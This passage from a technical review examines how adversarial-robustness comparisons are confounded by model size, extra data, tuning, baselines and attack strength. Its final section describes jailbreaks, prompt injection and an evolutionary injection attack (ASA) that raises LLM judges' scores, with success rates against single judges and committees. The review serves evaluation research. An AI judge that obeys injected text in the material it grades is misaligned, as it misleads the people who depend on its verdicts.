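Huang, Lu and colleagues highlight a different comparison, 61.10% for RobustResNet-A4 against 60.07% for WRN-70-16, both without extra data. The 60.07% comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, who used their own training recipe, so the one-point gap combines the effect of the architecture with that of any differences between the recipes. The 3.49-point gap in the table is the better estimate of the architecture's effect, at least under that version of TRADES. Finding the design required training more than 1,200 networks, and some of the gain on CIFAR-10 could come from choosing the best network on that dataset. However, the same network also led by 2.88 points on CIFAR-100.

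### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches and, in each layer, lets every patch draw information from all the others. Until recently, ViTs trailed WideResNets in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best transformer in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench reaches 57.58%, even though it was trained with extra data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for a transformer called ViT-L/2, compared with 71.07% for what it describes as a WRN-70-16.

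The 71.07% belongs to RaWRN-70-16, a modified WideResNet. The standard WRN-70-16 scored 70.69%. Both learned from 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, and the transformer used the same images for 10,000. After 2,000 epochs, a ViT-L/2 scored 72.17%. The advertised gain therefore splits into

$$74.97-71.07 = (72.17-71.07) + (74.97-72.17) = 1.10 + 2.80$$

and 72% of it came with the longer training. Nobody trained the WideResNet for 10,000 epochs on these images, so the comparison can credit the transformer with at most the 1.10 points, or 1.48 against the standard network. The closest thing to a long-trained rival is Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16, with 73.71%. It also had 10,000 epochs, according to Wu, Song and colleagues, but it learned from more and better generated images.

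Even the 1.10-point difference is not measured at equal computation. ViT-L/2 and RaWRN-70-16 have similar numbers of parameters, at 302 million and 267 million, but ViT-L/2 may need far more operations per image. The smaller ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and needs 21.85 billion operations per image. If operations grow in proportion to parameters, ViT-L/2 needs about 78 billion, twice as many as a WRN-70-16.

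ViT-B/2's result is the stronger evidence for transformers. After 2,000 epochs it scored 71.31%, 0.62 points above the standard WRN-70-16. That lead is small for single training runs, but ViT-B/2 achieved it with a third of the parameters and 56% of the arithmetic.

The two kinds of network also needed different settings. WideResNets do best with a TRADES penalty weight (β) of 5, whereas ViT-B/2 did best at 3. At β = 5, ViT-B/2's lead would have been 0.29 points. With SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 classified only 75.06% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. Wu, Song and colleagues therefore had good reason to change the optimiser. The change did not by itself produce the transformer's lead, because a WRN-28-10 scored almost the same under attack with either optimiser (67.31% and 67.42%).

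The result also depends on the generated images. ViT-B/2 scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD when it was trained only on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, and 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of its training data. Without generated images, the WideResNet might well have scored higher than ViT-B/2.

### Extra training data

Gowal, Qin and colleagues have two WRN-70-16 entries in RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 57.14% and 65.87%. The second network was also trained on web photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which a separate classifier had labelled. The 8.73-point gap is larger than the gain from ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 under a single training recipe. The two entries also differ in a few other settings, including the batch size and learning-rate schedule. Gowal, Qin and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training on WRN-28-10 with and without extra photographs,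 and adding 500,000 of them raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%.

Matching the number of extra images is not enough for a fair comparison. Gowal, Qin and colleagues used a different classifier to choose a new set of 500,000 photographs from the same collection and gained another 0.71 points. The result was 1.83 points lower with only the 200,000 highest-scoring photographs than with 500,000. It was also 0.23 points lower with a million, probably because the additional photographs resembled CIFAR-10 less. Showing the original set of extra photographs more often during training added 0.95 points. TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.04 points in the same setting, so a careless choice of images could hide the whole benefit of TRADES.

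Extra data can also change which method performs better. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. It beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.13 points without extra data but fell 0.16 points behind when both used it.

The RobustBench leaderboard has a column for extra data, but it gives networks trained on generated images a cross, meaning no extra data. The first-place entry has a cross even though it used 300 million generated images. Filtering the table for models without extra data therefore leaves networks that saw only the 50,000 original photographs alongside networks that saw thousands of times as many images.

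### Early stopping and TRADES at equal width

The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks often peaks partway through training and then falls on new images while still rising on the training images. Early stopping means keeping the weights from the peak, which researchers find by attacking validation images at regular intervals.

Three entries in RobustBench seem to show how much network size matters. Mądry and colleagues' entry has 44.04% robust accuracy and TRADES has 53.08%, both with a WRN-34-10, which has 46 million parameters. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper, reached 53.42% using ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, but with a WRN-34-20, which has 186 million parameters. Because the networks differ in size, one can't conclude from these figures that early stopping is worth nine points or that TRADES adds nothing to it.

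Several groups have since run both methods at equal width. Most recently, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used them as baselines for a new defence. The scores are for CIFAR-10 without extra data, under AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
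| WRN-28-10, early stopping (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) | 50.80 | 51.91 | 1.11 |
| WRN-34-12, best weights (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | 49.18 | 51.83 | 2.65 |
| WRN-34-12, final weights (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | 46.06 | 48.48 | 2.42 |
| WRN-34-10 (Gonçalves and colleagues) | 48.18 | 49.33 | 1.15 |

TRADES outperforms ordinary adversarial training by one to three percentage points when both methods use early stopping or neither does. Early stopping adds about three points to either method on WRN-34-12, so using it for only one method can reverse the order. Ordinary adversarial training with its best weights reaches 49.18%, compared with 48.48% for TRADES with its final weights. With 500,000 extra images, early stopping made almost no difference to the same network (60.96% against 60.90%), so the size of the bias from stopping only one method early also depends on the training data.

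Gowal, Qin and colleagues dispute the claim that early stopping makes ordinary adversarial training as good as TRADES, although their own results do not rule it out entirely. When they trained the ordinary method against perturbations of up to 9.6/255 but still tested it at 8/255, it reached 51.81%, only 0.10 points behind TRADES. They report that TRADES did not benefit from larger perturbations in the same way. With extra photographs, TRADES kept a lead of 0.68 points.

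Weight averaging can distort a comparison just as badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses benchmark results in which multi-step adversarial training of a ResNet-18 scores 44.33% without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. The paper's method, which takes less compute and also averages the weights, scores 50.45%, about six points above the baseline without averaging but level with the averaged one. In experiments by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, averaging added only 1.41 points to a WRN-28-10, so its value evidently depends on the rest of the setup.

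### Tuning budgets

A tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for a method before reporting its best result. A new method usually gets a large one, because its developers want it to work. The baseline often gets a single run, with the settings its developers recommended, perhaps for another network or dataset.

Some of the resulting advantage is pure luck. Suppose that k settings are equally good and that results vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The best of the k results will then exceed the average by about

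$$a_k\,\sigma, \qquad a_2 \approx 0.56,\quad a_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad a_{100}\approx 2.51$$

Gowal, Qin and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten runs. With that much variation, picking the best of ten settings that have no real effect yields an apparent gain of 0.35 points, and picking the best of a hundred yields 0.58. Choosing the setting on validation images and rerunning it with new random seeds before testing removes this bias.

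The rest of the advantage is real but comes from the training settings. Tuning these can overturn a finding that several groups have repeated. Earlier studies found that smooth activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) gave better robustness than the standard one, ReLU, but most used small networks and one fixed set of training settings. Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned weight decay, which penalises large weights, separately for each function. The smooth functions then had no advantage in most cases under basic adversarial training, though one of them did help under a more advanced recipe.

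*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* contains a clear example of unequal tuning. Its method includes a penalty based on an idea from the earlier method NuAT, with a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10. With that weight on CIFAR-100, the new method collapsed to 11.2%, and a search over smaller weights raised its score to 27.15%. NuAT's score on CIFAR-100, taken from the benchmark's released results, is 14.41%. NuAT received no comparable search for this comparison, so the 12.7-point lead over it is weak evidence about the other parts of the new method. The 0.51-point lead over LIET, the strongest of the low-compute rivals, is more informative.

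### Copied and rerun baselines

That paper takes all its baseline figures from the benchmark and states that it retrained none of the baselines. Every method used the same network and attack, trained for 100 epochs on the same split of 49,000 training and 1,000 validation images, and followed the same rule for choosing weights. The benchmark also reports the spread over several runs. Copying figures is safest under these conditions. Training time still differed, with one run of the new method taking 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of its low-compute rivals.

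Without a shared protocol, a figure copied from another group reflects that group's entire recipe. Mądry and colleagues' figure is 44.04%, but Gonçalves and colleagues got 48.18% from ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture. A new method using that second recipe could therefore add nothing and still beat the copied figure by four points. Researchers who copy a figure also lack the baseline's predictions on individual images, which they need for the more precise standard error given earlier.

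Rerunning competing defences removes these sources of unfairness only if the reruns are done well. Gonçalves and colleagues propose A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals and can be added to an existing architecture. They tested it on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 against seven other add-on defences, running each from its official code with the recommended settings. On WRN-34-10 with ordinary adversarial training, A3 raised robust accuracy from 48.18% to 51.62%, while the best competing defence reached 49.10%. The shared training recipe makes this much better evidence for A3 than a comparison with published scores would be.

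The defences shared a backbone but differed in size. A3 adds 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, while FTA2C, a competing defence, adds 10.71 million and almost doubles the network. The extra parameters favour FTA2C, which strengthens the case for A3, because A3 still scored higher with ordinary adversarial training (47.28% to 45.42%).

The baselines are weaker than they could be. TRADES scored 49.33% on WRN-34-10 in these reruns, and adding A3 raised it to 51.41%. The original TRADES network has the same architecture and scores 53.08% on the leaderboard, at a very slightly smaller perturbation limit. The experiment supports the claim that A3 helps under this training recipe, but it does not show whether A3 would help a well-trained TRADES network. The results also almost certainly contain a copying error, because all seven CIFAR-10 figures for the rival method RiFT combined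 with MART on WRN-34-10 are identical to those for RiFT combined with TRADES.

The best safeguard is to rerun the baseline and check it against the published score, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues did. Their ordinary adversarial training of a WRN-34-20 reached 52.91%, against 53.38% for the published network under the same attacks, and their TRADES network with extra photographs reached 59.45%, against 59.47%. After confirming their baselines, they combined three existing techniques (TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function) on WRN-34-20 and reached 56.82%, almost four points above their 52.91% baseline.

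### A graph benchmark with equal tuning

The most thorough recent attempt at equal treatment concerns graph neural networks rather than image classifiers. These models classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker tries to change a node's predicted class by adding or removing links. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated seven attacks and eight defences on six datasets, with up to 453,461 training runs. One attack was a deliberately naive method that chooses links from simple node properties and uses no gradients.

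The study used the same five random splits of each dataset for every model and repeated each test three times. Every model's settings were chosen on validation data before any attack. The attackers trained substitute models to plan their changes, with settings chosen from the same range as those of the models under attack. Each test used 50 target nodes, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Earlier studies had mostly picked 40 targets without regard to the number of links.

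The choice of target nodes and the tuning of the attacked model both changed the results considerably. Nodes with many links were hard to attack even without a defence, with error rates between 5% and 28%, so the earlier choice of targets had made the attacks look stronger than they were. Tuning the attacked model changed one attack's success against one type of network by an average of 15.27 points. Tuned models were generally easier to attack than untuned ones on two datasets, but sometimes harder on a third.

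The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the data. On graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class, the Nettack attack had an average rank of 1.64 against undefended models. On graphs where they tend not to, its average rank was 5.48, while the naive attack rose from last place to an average rank of 2.33. Against defended models on the first kind of graph, the naive attack did the most damage in 19 of 45 tests where the attacker changed the graph after training, and in 18 of 45 where the attacker changed it before training. An elaborate attack that does no more damage than the naive one is a poor test of a defence.

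Ngo and colleagues tuned the number of layers and the width of each model, among other settings, so two defended models could have different capacities. Their benchmark therefore compares methods as a competent user would deploy them. Measuring how much a defence contributes on one particular network would still require holding the architecture constant.

### Stand-ins for missing baselines

A published result for an undefended model with the same architecture is not always available. Bunzel's VanillaBench uses one for 90 of its 186 defended models and a related network for 94. For example, WRN-40-8 stands in for WRN-70-16, although it has only about a seventh of the parameters.

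This stand-in baseline makes large robust networks look better than they should. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is 95.34%, below the 96.0% that VanillaBench uses for WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues' defended WRN-28-10 scores 92.44% on those images and their WRN-70-16 scores 93.25%, so the accuracy apparently lost to the defence falls from 3.56 points to 2.09 with the larger network. Only 0.81 points of that 1.47-point improvement come from the defended models, and the other 0.66 come from the lower baseline.

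On CIFAR-100, the average drop is 17.47 points across all 38 models and 13.96 points across the ten with an exact match. Part of this difference may be due to which ten models have a match.

Networks with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. The undefended WRN-28-10 in RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, 1.22 points below the VanillaBench figure for the same architecture. Using the RobustBench network as the baseline would reduce the accuracy loss attributed to Wang and colleagues' defended WRN-28-10 from 3.56 points to 2.34. The defended network was also trained on 20 million generated images, which neither undefended network had. Measuring the accuracy lost to the defence would require a WRN-28-10 trained in the ordinary way on the same 20 million images.

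## Matching the strength of the attack

Two models can match in size, data and tuning and still get an unfair comparison, because the same attack may search one of them less effectively than the other. Write R(f) for the true robust accuracy of model f, and s(f) for the attack's shortfall, which is the share of images that some allowed perturbation would fool but the attack doesn't. The measured accuracy is A(f) = R(f) + s(f), so for a large and a small model

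$$A_{\text{large}} - A_{\text{small}} = \big(R_{\text{large}} - R_{\text{small}}\big) + \big(s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{small}}\big)$$

Even with the same settings, an attack can fall short of the worst case by different amounts on two models. If the shortfall grows with model size, larger models will look more robust than they are.

### Vanishing gradients in wide networks

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is −log p when the network gives the true class probability p. If the true class outscores every other class by about 17, p is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the gradient is zero or too inaccurate to follow. A network can reach such scores without becoming more robust, because doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles the gaps between its scores but doesn't change its answers.

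This problem affected the width comparison in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. Correcting the attack, mainly by keeping the loss away from zero, cut the widest network's lead from 10.14 points to 0.41. The CIFAR-10 networks were undefended, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the attack limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The correction made less difference with other attacks but generally reduced wide networks' advantage. It is still unexplained why wider networks depend more on vanishing loss.

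The same paper removed weights from a large undefended WideResNet in stages. As the network shrank, its accuracy under uncorrected PGD fell by more than 25 points without weight decay but rose by 3.5 points with it. Under the corrected attack, accuracy changed by less than one point without weight decay and less than 0.4 points with it. The uncorrected results could therefore have supported the conclusion that reducing capacity hurts robustness or that it helps.

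Adversarially trained networks are much less affected. On one such WideResNet, the correction lowered accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82%. But even a corrected attack can miss perturbations that fool the network. For one small digit classifier, exact methods gave a true robust accuracy of 52.40%, while PGD gave 54.96% and the corrected version gave 54.09%, overestimates of 2.56 and 1.69 points.

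### Confident members and too few steps

Averaging the members' probabilities creates a similar problem in committees. With two classes, let k_m be the gap between member m's scores for the right and wrong class, and p_m its probability for the right one. The gradient of the committee's average probability is

$$\nabla_x\,\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla_x k_m$$

A very confident member contributes almost nothing to this gradient, even though it strongly affects the committee's answer. Suppose two members give the right class a probability of 0.9999 and a third gives it 0.6. The third member's weight in the gradient is 0.24, and the other two have weights of 0.0001 each. PGD will therefore lower the third member's probability almost exclusively, but even if that probability falls to zero, the average will be 0.67 and the committee will still be right. Fooling the other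 members may take many more steps, and their gradients may be too small to compute accurately.

For example, *Strength in Numbers* tested a single undefended WRN-28-10 and an undefended pair of them alongside its adversarially trained models. Under 20 steps of the Adam-based attack, the pair averaged 30% over the last ten evaluations in training, and the single network averaged 1%. The 500-step test used each model's selected checkpoint, where the 20-step scores were somewhat higher.

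| Accuracy at the selected checkpoint (%) | One undefended network | Two undefended networks | Two networks, jointly adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Adam steps | 9 | 38 | 52 |
| 500 Adam steps | 4 | 2 | 52 |
| Examples made on other networks | 26 | 22 | 85 |

After 20 attack steps, the undefended pair appears 29 points better than the single network, but after 500 it is two points worse. Both models faced the same number of steps in each comparison, but 20 steps left far more of the pair's weaknesses undiscovered than of the single network's.

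The last row would have revealed the problem without the longer attack. Altered images made on other networks lowered the pair's accuracy to 22%, while the 20-step attack, which had full access to the pair, lowered it only to 38%. An attacker with full access could have used the same images, so if accuracy is higher under a white-box attack than under a black-box attack at the same limit, the white-box attack's search was poor.

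The jointly trained pair lost no accuracy when the attack was increased from 20 to 500 steps, which supports its five-point lead over the wider single network. For the four-member version, the researchers doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100. They also averaged raw scores instead of probabilities to test whether saturation had protected the ensemble from the attack. Accuracy fell only from 49.7% to 48.7%, and some of that drop may come from combining the members in a way they weren't trained for.

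Training choices can also increase the number of steps an attack needs. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation*, a network trained with excessive weight decay had 7.11% accuracy after five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture without weight decay. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy was below 0.1%.

### A suited attack on ADP, GAL and DVERGE

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) introduced an adaptive attack for committees, the usual term for an attack designed around a particular defence. It gives more weight to the members whose errors would most change the committee's answer. Yu and colleagues tried it on ResNet-20 committees trained with ADP, GAL and DVERGE, which encourage members to differ in their wrong-class probabilities, gradients and weaknesses respectively. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for committees that average probabilities, at a limit of 0.01.

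| Accuracy under attack (%) | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA | PGD minus MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 5.64 |
| ADP, 8 members | 9.22 | 3.94 | 1.32 | 7.90 |
| GAL, 3 members | 8.13 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 7.62 |
| GAL, 8 members | 53.39 | 37.46 | 27.44 | 25.95 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 44.49 | 30.58 | 25.26 | 19.23 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.13 | 56.71 | 55.57 | 3.56 |

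The last column is a minimum estimate of PGD's shortfall. It grows with the number of members for ADP and especially for GAL, but shrinks for DVERGE. Going from three to eight members appears to improve GAL by 45.3 points under PGD but only 26.9 under MORA, so at least 18 points of the gain under PGD came from the weakness of the attack. A weak attack doesn't always favour the larger ensemble, so no standard correction for size would work.

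The choice of attack also distorts comparisons between ensembles of equal size. With eight members each, DVERGE leads GAL by 5.7 points under PGD and by 28.1 under MORA. With three members each, its lead falls from 36.4 points under PGD to 24.8 under MORA.

MORA used at most about 1,400 steps per image and AutoAttack about 4,900, so MORA's stronger result didn't come from taking more steps. Yu and colleagues also tested the same members with averaged raw scores, which removes the saturation problem. PGD's shortfall then dropped to 0.46 points on eight DVERGE members but was still 23.0 on eight GAL members, so saturation can't explain most of the shortfall on GAL. A more likely cause is GAL's training, which makes the members' gradients point in different directions so that they partly cancel when averaged.

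Adversarial training again makes attacks more reliable. For DVERGE ensembles that also had adversarial training and averaged their members' probabilities, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.1 points of that under MORA at every ensemble size, with a perturbation limit of 0.03. Robust accuracy fell from 42.65% with three members to 39.35% with eight, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by about three points.

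### Members chosen at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each prediction, so it takes no more computation to run than a single network. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues proposed a way to train one and reported a gain of about 15 points over ordinary adversarial training. The usual attack on these ensembles raises the members' expected loss. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

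For example, suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 away from an image, and the attacker can move the image by a distance of 1. Moving it straight towards either boundary crosses that boundary, so the system will be wrong whenever it picks that classifier. But an attack that raises the expected loss in effect targets the average of the two classifiers, which the system never uses to answer. This attack moves the image about 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither.

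Dbouk and Shanbhag retested the method with an attack that targets the members' actual predictions. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 45.66% under PGD. A randomised pair scored 61.10% under the usual attack and 40.71% under theirs. Across all five architectures they tried, the usual attack showed apparent gains of 8.8 to 15.4 points, while theirs showed losses of 3.2 to 6.1 points.

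The single networks in this comparison faced only PGD, which could have made them look more robust than they were. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of choosing each member, using their own attack throughout. The system was most robust when it always chose the first member, which is the ordinary adversarially trained network, so using the second member only reduced robustness.

Adding ten random restarts to the unsuitable attack didn't help. It measured 62.95% with them, slightly higher than the 61.10% without them.

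### Transformations or the number of members

In another kind of ensemble, each model is trained on images altered by a particular transformation, such as rotation, added noise or compression. If such an ensemble resists attack, either the transformations or the number of models could be responsible. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined a published defence with 72 transformations. They separated reversible transformations, such as flips and rotations, from those that lose information, such as blurring, and varied the number of models of each kind in an ensemble.

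Committee members trained on reversible transformations still shared many weaknesses. On average, 59.71% of the PGD examples made on one member also fooled others, and examples made on the most suitable single member lowered the whole committee's accuracy to 32.64%. Some attacks did little harm when aimed at one member but much more when Liao and colleagues combined the alterations made against all of them. The combined DeepFool alterations, for example, lowered accuracy to around 20%.

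Committees that used irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy under PGD, around ten points more than those that used reversible ones. Adding members made little difference, so Liao and colleagues attribute the limited robustness mainly to the irreversible transformations. However, they could test the irreversible committees only with examples transferred from other models, because their combined attack has to undo each transformation. Some of the ten-point advantage may therefore come from the weaker test.

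### New components on a known network

Some studies add a defensive component to a network that others have already trained and tested. For three such CIFAR-10 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard, attacks suited to the defence have since lowered the score.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Base network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
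| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block on WRN-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse modifies the signals inside a trained network, and the Neural ODE entry adds a block that processes the network's features by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the components appear to add 1.57, 1.01 and 4.72 points. Under the best known attacks, all three systems score lower than their base models, by 0.61, 2.13 and 2.36 points.

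The shared base makes these failures visible. It has the same main architecture, training and data as the defended system, so comparing their scores shows whether the added component helped. If the Neural ODE system had used a new network, 64.20% would still have looked like a strong result. The attacker can also use the base as a well-behaved model for making examples. The 64.20% comes from combining AutoAttack with examples transferred from the base network, and the added block evidently failed to stop those examples.

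These comparisons remove the evidence that the components improve robustness. They don't prove that the components reduce it, because the attacks on the bases may have been less well suited to them, and the bases' true scores could be lower too.

Such large corrections are rare on the leaderboard. Only five of its 99 entries have a best known score more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. These are the Neural ODE entry, the two MeanSparse entries, MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, and a 2020 defence with an unusual activation function, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. None of the five is a single standard network, so AutoAttack may be adequate for most ordinary adversarially trained models and less reliable for systems with extra parts. RobustBench has a column for potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, which flags the Neural ODE entry but neither of the MeanSparse entries.

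### The dispute over ADP

Researchers have also disagreed about whether an attack can be unfairly strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences. Against ADP they used the B&B attack, which starts from an image that already fools the model and looks for a smaller alteration that also fools it.

Bui and colleagues objected that the starting images came from PGD with a limit of 0.15, or about 38/255, whereas ADP had trained on perturbations between 0.01 and 0.05. This PGD attack alone reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so they thought B&B had contributed very little. They repeated the test with the initial PGD attack limited to 8/255 and 16/255.

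The objection is mistaken because robust accuracy depends on whether any perturbation within the limit fools the model, and the attacker may search for one from any starting point. A start at 0.15 would be unfair only if the test counted final perturbations above the stated limit, and Bui and colleagues don't report that it did. Their own 16/255 test may have counted such perturbations. It lowered the accuracy of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 from 37.0% to 4.9%, and a better starting point alone is unlikely to cause that large a drop. They attribute the low scores to the attack being twice as strong as the models were trained to resist.

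ADP shows no advantage under the milder test either. With three ResNet-20 members and an 8/255 start, ADP scored 38.3% and the plain committee 39.3%. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 17.6% and 18.4%. Both gaps are within sampling error for 1,000 images. ADP clearly led the plain committee only under PGD and its close relatives, by about one point. With a simpler architecture, however, ADP led by 2.6 points under AutoAttack with three members but trailed by 0.6 with two.

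These ensembles all had adversarial training. ADP fares much worse without it. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, the accuracy originally reported for three members was 48.4%, but it is 0.34% under the MORA attack.

### Steps, queries, computation and convergence

Researchers can match the effort of an attack in several ways, and the right one depends on the question.

Using the same number of attack steps is useful for repeating a published protocol or monitoring similar networks during training. But it is a poor way to compare an ensemble with a single network, as the undefended pair in *Strength in Numbers* shows.

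Comparing defences at an equal number of queries is appropriate when a black-box attacker pays for each answer or can submit only a limited number of inputs. For this attacker, one input to a committee counts as one query, however many members the committee has. The result shows how many images withstand an attack with that many queries.

A single pass through a WRN-70-16 takes nearly eight times as many operations as one through a WRN-28-10, so a computation budget that allows 100 attack steps on the smaller network allows only 13 on the larger. Using the same budget for both is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much computation an attack needs, but robust accuracy measured this way would favour the larger network simply because each attack step takes more computation.

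To estimate how many images withstand every allowed perturbation, researchers should attack each model until its accuracy stops falling, even if one model needs many more steps. A plateau is necessary but not sufficient, because the attack may be stuck. Restarting the unsuitable attack on randomised ensembles didn't lower their accuracy, and eight GAL members appeared almost twice as robust under 500 steps of PGD as under MORA. A careful test therefore also uses attacks that work in different ways, including one suited to the defence.

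AutoAttack has the same maximum effort for every model, but its actual effort varies because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured this effort in queries, counting every forward or backward pass through the model. At the usual pixel limits, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the 13 models set aside for testing. Their figures imply that it uses about 9,800 queries on an image that survives. Equalising the average across models would therefore mean stopping the attack earlier on the images that robust models get right.

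The study, published in July, offers sets of attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger set extends the smaller one, and all look for the smallest change that fools the model, so a single run measures its accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. Whether 4,000 queries are enough depends on the kind of perturbation. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered the scores of the 13 test models by at most 0.6 points at the usual pixel limits, but by up to 3.2 points with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes.

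The 12,000-query sets were stronger than AutoAttack when changes were limited by straight-line distance, with scores 1.5 points lower on average. At the usual pixel limits, they were weaker by 0.2 points. Rankings also depended on the size of the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the allowed straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, so a comparison at a single limit can be incomplete even when the attacks are equally thorough.

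Scionis and colleagues point out that unequal budgets can sometimes settle a comparison. If a new defence already scores lower after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, evaluators can reject it, because further queries can only lower its score. Stopping there saves two thirds of the queries. A new defence that scores higher after the smaller budget still needs the full test.

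Even rejecting the new defence assumes that the attacks work well on the established one. The established defence's score after 12,000 queries is also an upper bound, and a better-suited attack might lower it below the new defence's score. The attack sets contain only white-box methods that follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these methods can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. An undefended or gradient-diversified committee could therefore keep an undeserved lead after 12,000 queries, so it should also be tested with transferred examples and an attack designed for committees before it serves as the standard for rejecting other defences.

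## Committees and model size in defences for language models

Comparisons of language-model defences have the same problem as comparisons of image defences, but deciding what to match is harder. The attacker writes text instead of changing pixels. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model should read but not obey, such as a web page or an essay. There is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, and researchers usually report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy.

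A developer can add capacity by using a larger model, adding a guard model that screens requests, letting several models vote, or giving one model more calls or more time to reason. Parameter counts don't reflect much of this. For example, seven calls to one model add no parameters but take seven times the computation of one call. Computation per request is a better common measure, although users care more about the delay, which stays short if the calls run in parallel.

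How the models are connected also matters. In a vote, sound models can overrule a faulty one, but in a chain, where each model works on the previous one's output, a single fault can spoil the result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) shows that if each of d models fails independently with probability V, and any failure makes the final answer wrong, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d. A chain of five models that each fail 10% of the time would fail 41% of the time.

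### Seven judges against one

Maloyan's doctoral thesis includes experiments on language models that act as judges. Such models grade essays, review code or compare the answers of other models, and a writer could use a prompt injection to raise a bad essay's grade. The main attack, ASA, evolves an attack text by generating variations and keeping those that work best, using up to 1,000 queries. It succeeds if it moves the judge's score by at least two points or reverses the judge's verdict.

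ASA succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes committees as the strongest protection identified in this research. But Gemma-3-4B was the weakest of the five judges tested alone, so the table compares the committees with all five. The experiments first appeared in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), which also includes a committee of three models with the same architecture.

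| Attack success rate (%) | Plain instruction | ASA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 45.7 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5 | 47.6 |
| Three models, mixed | 29.3 | 39.4 |
| Five models, mixed | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4 | 19.3 |

Chapter 4 of the thesis gives individual rates for only these five models, so a committee of seven different models must include at least two whose individual rates it doesn't give. The 2025 paper describes the committees only as "varied combinations of model sizes and architectures". Readers therefore can't compare the committee with its best member.

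The best available substitute is Claude-3-Opus, at 42.9%. Switching from Gemma-3-4B to Claude-3-Opus would remove 30.9 of the 54.5 points without any committee, leaving 23.6 points for the vote to remove. Larger committees have a clear advantage over Claude-3-Opus alone, but a mixed committee of three does not. The committee of three leads by 3.5 points under ASA and by 0.5 under the plain instruction, and the thesis gives 95% intervals of almost seven points either way for both ASA rates. Both proprietary models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges.

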